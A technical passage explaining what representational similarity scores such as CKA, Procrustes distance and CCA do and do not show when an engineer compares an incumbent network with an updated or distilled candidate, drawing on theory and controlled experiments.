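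This matters little when comparing one incumbent with one candidate, but it matters more for a model that a company updates repeatedly. If each release has a CKA of 0.99 with the one before it, the tenth update could have a CKA of only 0.15 with the original. A CKA of 0.99 is an angle of 8.1°, and ten such steps in the same direction come to 81°. Subtracting 0.01 ten times would wrongly give about 0.90. Real updates probably don't all push in one direction, but high scores between neighbouring versions don't rule it out. Comparing each new candidate with the original model as well would show whether this has happened.

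## Theory: what a similarity score implies about outputs

An engineer who gets a high similarity score for an incumbent and a candidate network would like to infer that the two will behave alike. Several groups have proved theorems about this inference and about the reverse, from similar outputs to similar representations, but each theorem holds only for particular measures and conditions. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one can't generally expect representational and functional similarity scores to correlate, although researchers have measured correlations in some settings.

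### CKA as average agreement between readouts

A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, like the one a linear probe computes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, asked how far the best readouts from two layers agree when both aim at the same target. Let $z$ be a list of $n$ target values, one per comparison input, and let $X$ be the incumbent's centered table of activations. The best weights $w$ are those that maximize

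$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{b}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards a readout that follows the target, and the second penalizes large weights. The solution is $w^* = X^\top z / nb$, so the readout is $XX^\top z / nb$. Similarly, the candidate's readout is $YY^\top z / nb$, and their dot product is proportional to $z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$.

We can average this agreement over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, such as labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss. The average is proportional to $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle$, the numerator of linear CKA, and normalizing it gives linear CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the normalized average agreement, over random targets, between the best readouts from two layers when the readout weights are penalized.

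Penalizing the size of the readout $Xw$ instead of the weights gives the mean squared canonical correlation if the layers have equal width. Penalizing both, as ridge regression does, gives the GULP distance (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022).

Harvey and colleagues also show that if $d$ is the Procrustes distance between suitably normalized layers, the average squared difference between their readouts is at most $(4d^2 - d^4)/\mathcal{R}$. Here $\mathcal{R}$, which is at least 2, is roughly the number of directions over which the two matrices of dot products differ. So a small Procrustes distance means the readouts are close on average. But the readouts can also be close on average when the Procrustes distance is large, if the layers differ slightly in many directions at once, which makes Procrustes distance the stricter measure.

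### Why an average does not settle one task

Two networks can have a high average similarity and still disagree completely on a particular task, as the toy layer from the previous section shows. In the incumbent, the first neuron separates inputs 1 and 2 by a wide margin, and the second separates inputs 3 and 4 by a narrow one. The candidate lacks the second neuron, but the CKA between the two is still 0.994. Suppose the task is to tell input 3 from input 4, with target values (0, 0, 1, −1). The incumbent's readout follows the target, while the candidate's is zero for every input.

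One reason is that the average includes the task of separating inputs 1 and 2, on which the two layers agree perfectly. The weight penalty also shrinks any readout that relies on a weak direction. The incumbent's readout for inputs 3 and 4 is a ninth the size of its readout for inputs 1 and 2, and because CKA multiplies readouts together, separating inputs 3 and 4 counts for only 1/81 as much. An adopter's real task isn't random, and it may depend mostly on weak directions.

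One could look at the worst task instead of the average. Harvey and colleagues show that the lowest agreement over all targets of length 1 is the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{2}(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)$, where $K_X = XX^\top/nb$ and $K_Y$ is the candidate's equivalent. This minimum is of limited use because it can't be above zero, even for a layer and its exact copy. Any centered layer gives a readout of zero for a target that has the same value for every input.

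GULP does better here because it measures a difference. Boix-Adserà and colleagues designed it to limit the gap in prediction performance for every regularized linear task, not just on average. The squared distance equals a sum of squared differences over $n$ perpendicular targets of length 1. No term can exceed the total, so a small total means a small difference on each task. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the GULP distance in the toy case is 0.83 for the lost neuron and 0.14 for the harmless tripling. An adopter would want this order, but it reverses once the penalty exceeds about 0.64.

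All of this applies to linear regression with the best possible weights. A trained classifier has its own final layer, which may not be the best readout for any of these targets.

### Similarity relative to a family of predictors

A guarantee that covers every task needs a stricter notion of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines one relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of predictors such as all linear maps or only rotations. Usable information is how much a layer's activations lower the best cross-entropy loss (the standard measure of error for predicted probabilities) that a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. Two layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are representationally similar under $\mathcal{V}$ if, given either layer, the input adds no usable information about the other. This means a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ given one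 layer's activations predicts the other layer no better when it also sees the input.

That condition is all or nothing. To get a continuous score, the paper assumes that the networks are deterministic and that prediction errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance. The score then becomes

$$S^{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1, Z_2) = \min\left(R^2_{1 \to 2},\; R^2_{2 \to 1}\right),$$

where $R^2_{1 \to 2}$ is the share of the variance in $Z_2$ that the best map in $\mathcal{V}$ can explain from $Z_1$. For linear maps, this is the regression score from the previous section, computed in both directions, with the lower value kept. The toy candidate with the lost neuron scores 0.90. Enlarging the family can only raise the score, so two layers can look different under rotations and nearly identical under arbitrary linear maps.

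The paper measures functional similarity by training a small map from one network's layer into the other network, whose remaining layers then produce the output. The score is the combined network's accuracy divided by the second network's own accuracy, again keeping the lower of the two directions' scores.

Representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. Suppose some map $\psi$ in $\mathcal{V}$ turns $Z_1$ into $Z_2$ exactly, and a predictor $h$ in $\mathcal{V}$ computes the answer to a task from $Z_2$. Then $h \circ \psi$, which applies $\psi$ and then $h$, computes the same answer from $Z_1$. It also belongs to $\mathcal{V}$ if $\mathcal{V}$ is closed under composition, as linear maps are. This holds for any task whose answer depends only on the input. The converse fails because two networks can keep the same information about a task while discarding different information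 about everything else.

To test this, the paper compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of an accuracy ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also had ratios above 0.95, as the theory allows.

A ratio of 0.95 is rather lenient for an adoption decision. It would allow accuracy to fall from 84% to 79.8%, and all the new errors could be on one rare kind of input. The experiment also included no transformers, the type of network used in BERT and most current language models, and it didn't compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones.

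If two layers are functionally similar on a fine-grained task, they are also functionally similar on any coarser version of it, under a similar closure condition. In tests on CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes fall into 20 broader groups, the paper reports only rare exceptions, which it attributes to noise in training the maps. Similarity on the coarse task doesn't guarantee similarity on the fine one, so an adopter should check with the most detailed labels available.

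The guarantee applies to the paper's own measure, not to CKA. The paper only hypothesizes that CKA tracks this measure, and it tests this by correlation. In fully connected networks, with rotation and uniform scaling as the family, the $R^2$ with the paper's measure was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. Even with a strong correlation, there can be exceptions like the toy candidate. A CKA of exactly 1 would be enough for the guarantee, because one layer must then be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other on the comparison inputs, but separately trained networks are unlikely to reach it. Networks with a low CKA can still be functionally similar, since shifting a subset of the inputs can lower CKA sharply while leaving the classes linearly separable.

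### From identical outputs to linearly related representations

Often an adopter already knows that two models give similar outputs and wonders whether they must also be similar inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}.$$

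Here $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation of the input, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label $y$. Many classifiers have this form, as do language models that predict the next token.

They start from an older result about models with identical outputs. Pick a reference label $y_0$. Then

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)^\top \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives every label the same probability as the first does on every input, the left-hand side is the same for both. Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $g(y) - g(y_0)$ for $M$ labels $y$, and define $L'$ the same way for the second model. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If $L$ is invertible, which requires more labels than dimensions, then $f(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top f'(x)$. The two representations therefore differ only by a linear map, which is the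 same for all inputs. For this map to be invertible, the representations must also span all $M$ dimensions.

Mean CCA is 1 for representations related in this way, but linear CKA can be lower. Even identical outputs therefore don't guarantee a high CKA.

### When outputs are close but not identical

In practice, two models' outputs are at best close, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the differences in log probability between the models, weighting each label by the probability that the first model gives it. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when their representations are far from linearly related.

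The construction starts with a model whose input representations form clusters, one per label. A second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the label vectors moved to match. Both models give the same top label for each input, but they rank the other labels differently. Lengthening the label vectors leaves the other labels with almost no probability, so the difference in ranking hardly affects the KL divergence between the models' outputs. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

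They found something similar in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply similar representations. It doesn't show that models with nearly identical outputs can have dissimilar representations, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. The networks' last hidden layers also had only two dimensions, which leaves each cluster few possible neighbours, so rearrangements of this kind may matter less in wider layers.

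If we measure the distance between two models' outputs in a way that gives unlikely labels more weight, a small distance again implies similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define such a distance from the variance of differences in log probabilities, across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55, so the bound is about 6.2, which is uninformative because dissimilarity cannot exceed 1.

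In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler distance. The logits are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the model converts them to probabilities, and $d_{\mathrm{logit}}$ is the root mean squared distance between the two models' centered logits. They proved that

$$\text{mean CCA} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M \mu_M},$$

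where $\mu_M$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their $M$ directions. If the logits barely vary in some direction, even a small logit distance guarantees little.

If neither model ever gives a label a probability below some $\tau$, a small KL divergence does limit the logit distance, but only very loosely. The squared distance $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$ is at most $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence, a factor of about 190,000 when $\tau = 0.001$.

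These results matter most to someone accepting a compressed copy, because standard distillation trains the student to minimize KL divergence from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained on KL divergence with students trained on differences in logits. One of their datasets contains bird images in 33 classes, each with one of 33 annotated attributes, such as crest colour. They tested whether a linear classifier could recover the attribute from the last hidden layer.

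| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but a linear classifier could recover almost none of the attributes from its representations, scoring close to the 0.03 expected from guessing. A buyer who compared only class accuracy would miss this. The logit students did much better on attributes but still scored 17 to 20 points below the teacher, despite a mean CCA of 0.99. These were small experiments, and nobody yet knows whether the same holds for large language models.

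Perfect CCA scores for both the representations $f$ and the label vectors $g$ don't guarantee the same outputs either. CCA allows different linear maps for $f$ and $g$, but the outputs depend on how the two combine.

### What deep linear networks show about hidden layers

The identifiability results cover only the last hidden representation. For earlier processing, Braun and colleagues fully solved a very simple case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. Because $W_2$ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, the matrix of dot products between different inputs' hidden activations can take almost any form without changing the output.

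The training data uniquely determine this matrix for networks with the smallest possible weights, and also for those with the smallest possible combination of hidden activations and output weights. The two conditions generally lead to different matrices, so two networks that compute the same function can get an imperfect score if each satisfies a different one. In simulations that moved networks at random among equally good solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably unless both networks satisfied one of these conditions. Regression scores depended more on which kind of solution the networks had than on whether they computed the same function.

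Ordinary training may avoid much of this trouble, because gradient descent seems to lead to solutions with small weights, and so do the explicit weight penalties that many engineers use. Two networks trained in the same way are therefore probably easier to compare than this theory alone implies.

Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network towards the unique representation, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. After they rescaled, duplicated or added neurons without changing the output, adding noise to the weights raised test error faster than before. This could matter to an engineer who plans to compress a model by rounding its weights, though the experiment used random noise, not rounding.

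Their result about new data is more worrying for adopters. In a linear network, performance on a second dataset can depend on input directions that never occurred in training. The hidden activations on the training inputs contain no information about how the network treats those directions, so comparing two such networks on these inputs can't show which will do better on new data. This problem seems less extreme in real networks, since Ding and colleagues found some trace of the HANS gap in BERT's activations.

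### Conditions to check before relying on a theorem

An adopter would need to check several conditions, some of which are easy to rule out.

- Labels and dimensions. The identifiability results need more labels than dimensions in the last hidden representation. GPT-2 satisfies this easily, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The BERT classifiers in the opening example have three labels and 768 dimensions, so the results don't apply to them.
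- Equal widths. Most of the identifiability results also require the two representations to have the same number of dimensions, which excludes many distilled students. Nielsen and colleagues have a preliminary bound for unequal widths.
- Closeness of outputs. The 2026 bound needs a logit distance that is small relative to $M\mu_M$. An adopter with both models' full logits can compute this, but matching accuracy or a low KL divergence is no substitute.
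- Exact mappings. The usable-information theorem requires each layer to be exactly recoverable from the other by a map in the chosen family. A regression score of 0.99 in both directions falls short of that.
- The models' own final layers. The readout and usable-information results concern what a suitable predictor could extract from a layer. To learn what the candidate will actually output, one has to run it.
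- The range of inputs. Each guarantee covers only the inputs or the distribution for which its conditions hold. An adopter can sample from current traffic, but can't check the conditions on kinds of input that customers haven't sent yet.

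## Controlled tests: which changes the measures notice

Few pairs of real networks meet the conditions of those theorems, so researchers have also tested the measures on representations whose relationship they already knew. They had either trained the networks identically or altered one representation themselves. A useful measure should give a high score when only something irrelevant has changed and a lower score when a layer has lost something that matters.

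### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues used a simple test of this kind to argue for CKA in 2019. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. The networks had nine layers besides the output layer, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

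| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the normalization | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 of median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of median distance | 99.1% |

Linear CKA matched nearly every layer to its counterpart, while PWCCA did no better than guessing and mean CCA did worse. Mean CCA probably did so badly because the layers differ in width. The first layers of these networks have 16,384 activations per image and the last has 64. Some weighted sum of 16,384 neurons will correlate well with almost any direction in a narrow layer, so a narrow layer can score higher with a much wider one than with its counterpart.

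The results for transformers fit this explanation, since all the layers of a transformer have the same width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models and compared their activations on 75,804 tokens, which is far more rows than a layer has neurons. Each model had 12 sublayers to match, so guessing would give 8%. Every measure did better than that, with accuracies between 36.9% and 98.1% depending on the measure and on where in the sublayer they recorded the activations. At one of the four recording points, linear CKA matched only 73.6% of the sublayers, while PWCCA matched 87.0% and RBF CKA matched 98.1%. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore a good reason to prefer CKA for convolutional layers with one row per image, but a weak reason to prefer it when comparing two BERT models on many tokens.

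CKA's results also matched an independent check. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.3%. According to CKA, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Tests with linear probes confirmed that these layers added little, because probe accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point of the network.

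Layer matching is a fairly weak test for an adoption decision, though, because it shows whether a measure can identify the closest layer but not whether that layer is close enough.

### Seed pairs compared with distant layers

Ding and colleagues made the test harder by also comparing layers within a single network. For five pairs of BERT-base models pretrained from different seeds, they measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. They expected the two models in a pair to have learned much the same thing, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to a distant layer of its own model.

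PWCCA failed this test. It put the two models' layer 7s further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of the same model. CKA did best, rating one model's layer 7 as closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance gave the right order only for layers at least four or five apart.

This result is compatible with the earlier test, in which PWCCA matched most transformer sublayers correctly. PWCCA can rank the right layer of another network as the closest even when it places all of that network's layers far away. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mostly to the weak principal components, which count heavily in CCA-based measures. These components carry over from layer to layer within one network but differ between networks.

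A large PWCCA distance between the incumbent and the candidate may mean nothing unless it exceeds the distance between networks that differ only in their random seed.

It's also debatable whether a measure should be insensitive to the seed, given the HANS results. Ding and colleagues' own correlation benchmarks suggest that some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed reflects real differences in behaviour.

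### Deleting principal components

In their second test, Ding and colleagues damaged the last layer of BERT-base by deleting its principal components one at a time, starting with the weakest of the 768. At each stage they measured the distance between the damaged and original layers and retrained the film-review probe, which had scored 80% on the intact layer (guessing gives 50%). They counted the damage as detectable once the distance exceeded the average distance between seed pairs.

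| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 345 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The formulas from earlier sections explain why. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the components in descending order and only the first $k$ remain, then

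$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_*}{\lVert X \rVert_F \lVert Y \rVert_F} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}}.$$

Suppose the variances of a 768-neuron layer's principal components are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping only the top 23 components discards 48% of the variance. The CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.99, but their Procrustes similarity is only 0.72. The normalized Procrustes distance depends on this similarity.

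Cloos and colleagues confirmed the pattern on five sets of recordings from monkey brains. They replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance. CKA fell roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance, and Procrustes similarity fell roughly in proportion to the variance itself. Procrustes distance is usually reported as an angle, which makes it even more sensitive to small changes.

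The deletion test matters most for someone deciding whether to accept a compressed copy, because one way to compress a layer is to drop its weakest components. CKA alone would be a poor check on such a copy. Even PWCCA, the most sensitive of the three measures, failed to detect a loss of almost five points. The thresholds come from one layer of one kind of model and one probing task, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other models, but the measures' order of sensitivity follows from how they weight components.

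### Moving some of the inputs

CKA can also make the opposite error and give a very low score to a change that the rest of the network could ignore. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple kind of change that they call subset translation. Start with a centered representation $X$ and choose a subset $S$ of the inputs. Leave the activations of $S$ where they are, and move those of all the other inputs by a distance $c$ in one fixed direction to get $Y$. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the move has no effect on anything the network computes afterwards. But as $c$ grows,

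$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \mathrm{mean}_{x \in S}(x) \rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}(\lVert x \rVert^2)} \cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

- $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$, the ones that stay put. The first factor is 1 when half of the inputs move, and close to 0 when nearly all of them do.
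- The second factor, the mean-norm ratio, compares the squared length of the average activation vector in $S$ with the average squared length over all inputs. If $S$ is a large random sample, its average is near zero and so is this factor. It is larger when $S$ already stood apart from the other inputs in $X$.
- $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It equals 10 if ten components share the variance equally, and 1 if a single component has all of it.

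The limit arises because a large enough move creates a new principal component in $Y$ that is much stronger than all the other components: the contrast between $S$ and the other inputs. CKA then depends almost entirely on how much of the variation in $X$ follows the same contrast, which is usually very little.

In the extreme case, $S$ is a single outlier. We can choose $S$ this way because moving every other input gives the same centered table as moving that one input in the opposite direction. With 10,000 comparison inputs, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1/9,999. If the input's activation vector had typical length before the move, the mean-norm ratio is 1. With an effective dimension of 10, CKA then tends to $\sqrt{10}/9{,}999$, or about 0.0003. This score suggests no similarity, even though the two representations are identical for 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs.

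The outlier has to be very far away for this to happen. In the same example, if it moves in a direction the layer doesn't otherwise use, it must move about 56 times the typical length of an activation vector to lower CKA to 0.7. With only 100 comparison inputs, about 6 times is enough. A single strange input therefore distorts CKA more easily in a small comparison set, though Davari and colleagues cite work that traced a misleading CKA pattern in large networks to a few dominant inputs.

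Davari and colleagues then tested larger groups by sampling 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moving one cube away from the other. Linear CKA between the original and moved arrangements quickly fell below 0.2, even though the arrangement of points inside each cube hadn't changed. RBF CKA fell in the same way at larger bandwidths, but not at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where the score depends mostly on nearby pairs. However, the version with that bandwidth was the least accurate of the RBF versions in the CIFAR-10 layer-matching test.

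They did the same with a real network, using its last hidden layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries of a linear classifier. The classifier could still label over 90% of the images correctly in both versions, while CKA dropped towards 0. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but it had to move much farther.

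I would not call every one of these low scores a mistake.

Moving a whole class is a real change in geometry, and it will affect a later layer unless that layer's weights are perpendicular to the move. A low CKA is a reason to look for the cause before rejecting a candidate.

### High scores for early layers that learned different things

Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between representations they expected to have little in common. They compared three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network: one that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one that had memorized the images with randomly assigned labels, and one that was untrained. Over five seeds, the early layers of the first network had relatively high CKA with those of the other two. Yet the filters in those layers, the small grids of weights applied across an image, looked drastically different. Linear probes on the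 first two layers also showed that the features weren't equally useful for classification.

This may happen because even random filters preserve the largest differences between images, such as overall brightness, and CKA depends mostly on large differences. But Kornblith and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks in their CIFAR experiments, so the effect may depend on the network's design and the layer's depth. An engineer can test for it by comparing the incumbent with an untrained network of the same design at each layer. Where the untrained network scores nearly as high as the candidate, a high CKA is weak evidence that the candidate has learned the same features as the incumbent.

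### Changing CKA while keeping the outputs

These examples involve changes made by hand or networks trained for different purposes. Davari and colleagues next asked whether further training could push CKA to a chosen value without affecting what a network does. They started with a convolutional network that scored 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and computed the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data) to bring these scores to a set of target values while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network. Whenever validation accuracy dropped too far, the procedure gave less weight to the CKA targets.

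| Network and measure | Original accuracy | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA (bandwidth 0.8 of median) | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

With linear CKA, accuracy changed by at most half a point. On corrupted images, the altered convolutional networks averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original. Davari and colleagues also made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot while keeping accuracy above 85%. Making layers dissimilar sometimes reduced accuracy more. The vision transformer lost 3.5 points, and the convolutional network lost 4.2 points with an RBF bandwidth of 0.4.

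A plot of the last hidden layer of the network trained to have similar layers showed that a group of inputs from one class had moved far away from all the others. Training had produced this subset translation without anyone specifying it.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained wide versions of ResNet-34, a common image network, until their CKA scores resembled those of a thin version. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The resemblance persisted on scans of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 training images, so testing on unfamiliar inputs wouldn't necessarily have exposed the manipulation.

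All of these scores compare layers within one network, whereas an adopter compares layers of two networks. The method doesn't seem limited to a single network, but these experiments don't test it across two. Ordinary training also doesn't optimize for a particular CKA value. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, but they urge particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with downloaded pretrained models. A buyer who told a supplier to reach a certain CKA with the incumbent network would give the supplier an incentive to tune the score directly.

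### Raising a score from random noise

Cloos and colleagues optimized a table of random numbers, rather than a network, to match recordings from monkey brains. As the similarity score rose, they checked whether a linear decoder could use the table to recover facts about the task, such as which direction the monkey was reaching.

In one set of recordings, the monkeys saw coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The optimized table reached a CKA near 1, but a decoder identified which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from the table than from the real recordings. The same happened when Cloos and colleagues used linear regression instead of CKA, without regularization or held-out data.

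They also looked for the score at which the table contained about 90% of the task information in the recordings. For a single dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for one, but another needed more than 0.8. A rule such as "accept the candidate if the score exceeds 0.9" therefore has no general justification, whichever measure it uses.

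These were brain recordings rather than layers of trained networks. But Cloos and colleagues got nearly the same order and timing of components when they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance in each principal component. The results seem to depend mainly on how unevenly the variance is spread, so they probably also apply to network layers in which a few components hold most of the variance.

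Some scores constrain others. Cloos and colleagues optimized two measures at once on one dataset and found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, while a high CKA was compatible with a much lower Procrustes score. The guarantee makes sense because if a rotation brings two tables close together, the dot products between inputs must be close too. An engineer who already has a high Procrustes score is therefore unlikely to learn much by adding CKA. A Procrustes score of 0.9 also meant that unregularized linear regression scored above 0.9, but the reverse did not hold.

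### Measures that use only the order of distances

An outlier can distort CKA because its dot products can be arbitrarily large. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the order of distances. Its triplet similarity index is the share of all input triplets for which both networks agree on whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. Two unrelated representations should score about 0.5 if ties are rare.

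Changing a few inputs can affect only the triplets that contain them. If $m$ of $N$ inputs change, the index changes by at most

$$1 - \frac{(N-m)(N-m-1)(N-m-2)}{N(N-1)(N-2)}.$$

If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, the index can fall by at most 0.0003, however far away the outlier is, while CKA can fall to about 0.0003. If 1% of the inputs change, the index can shift by about 0.03. Soares and colleagues prove a similar bound for an index that compares the distances between two separate pairs of inputs.

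Without ties, the triplet index equals 1 exactly when neighbour overlap is 1 for every number of neighbours from 1 to $N-2$. The bound doesn't apply directly to neighbour overlap with a fixed $k$, but a rough count gives a similar figure. On average, an input appears in the neighbour lists of $k$ others. If it moves far away, each of those lists loses one of its $k$ members, which lowers the overlap by at most $1/k$ per list and 1 in total. The input's own list may also change completely, which lowers the total by at most another 1. Averaged over 10,000 inputs, the loss is about 0.0002.

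This robustness also makes a real failure on a rare input as hard to detect as a harmless outlier. If a candidate mishandles one important input in 10,000, the triplet index still can't fall by more than 0.0003. Rank-based measures can also miss the merging of two inputs that were already close, as happened in the toy layer. They're useful for checking whether a low CKA comes from a few extreme inputs, but they're poor at finding rare problems.

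### Choosing a second measure

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance. Which measure helps depends on the failure. The table shows the results of four measures on the two worked examples above. Linear regression predicts the incumbent from the candidate. In the outlier rows, ten components share the variance equally and the outlier moves in an unused direction.

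| Change to the layer | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Linear regression | Triplet index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 745 of 768 components deleted | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.52 | Depends on the data |
| One input in 10,000 moved 56 typical lengths | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 | At least 0.9997 |
| The same input moved without limit | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 1 | At least 0.9997 |

Procrustes distance would detect the deleted components, but it is only somewhat less vulnerable to outliers than CKA. Linear regression handles both cases well, as it did with the toy layer. In another experiment, Davari and colleagues multiplied artificial activations by random invertible matrices. CKA dropped to 0, whereas linear regression would still return 1.

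Regression needs many more inputs than neurons, and it matched fewer than half of the layers in the CIFAR-10 test. For BERT-sized layers with tens of thousands of tokens, running both regression and linear CKA seems a sensible default. If CKA is high and regression is low, the candidate has probably lost weaker components. If CKA is low and regression is high, a plot of the first two principal components may show an outlier or a group that has moved.

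A second measure helps less against deliberate tuning, because Cloos and colleagues could raise every measure they tried by optimizing it directly, and could optimize two at once. A buyer who suspects tuning would do better to choose the measures after the model arrives. The early-layer problem calls for probes, because a similarity score doesn't measure whether features are useful for a particular task.

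## Effects of the comparison inputs and their number

A similarity score depends on the comparison inputs as well as the two networks. With too few inputs, ordinary CKA can be close to 1 for networks that have nothing in common. Adding inputs fixes that problem, but the score can still be high because the inputs resemble one another in ways that any network would preserve. The score may also change when the inputs come from a different source.

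### Why few inputs give high scores

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two tables of independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1, each with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. They represent two unrelated layers, so their CKA should be about 0. We can estimate its actual value from the averages of its numerator, $\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$, and its denominator, $\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F$.

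After centering, each column behaves like $n-1$ independent numbers, so each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n-1$ products with mean zero. The mean square of each entry is $n-1$, and there are $p^2$ entries, so the numerator averages $p^2(n-1)$.

In the denominator, each of the $p$ diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ is a sum of $n-1$ squares, with a mean square of $(n-1)(n+1)$. The other $p(p-1)$ entries have a mean square of $n-1$. Together they come to $p(n-1)(n+p)$, and $Y^\top Y$ gives the same total. Dividing gives

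$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p^2(n-1)}{p(n-1)(n+p)} = \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

For two layers of 768 neurons, this is 0.88 with 100 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000.

The bias comes from the dot product of each input with itself, on the diagonal of $XX^\top$. These entries are always positive, so they match between any two networks. In the random tables, a diagonal entry is about $p$ and an off-diagonal entry is typically around $\pm\sqrt{p}$. The $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $np^2$ to the sum of squares, and the off-diagonal entries contribute about $n^2p$. The diagonal's share is $p/(n+p)$, the same as the score.

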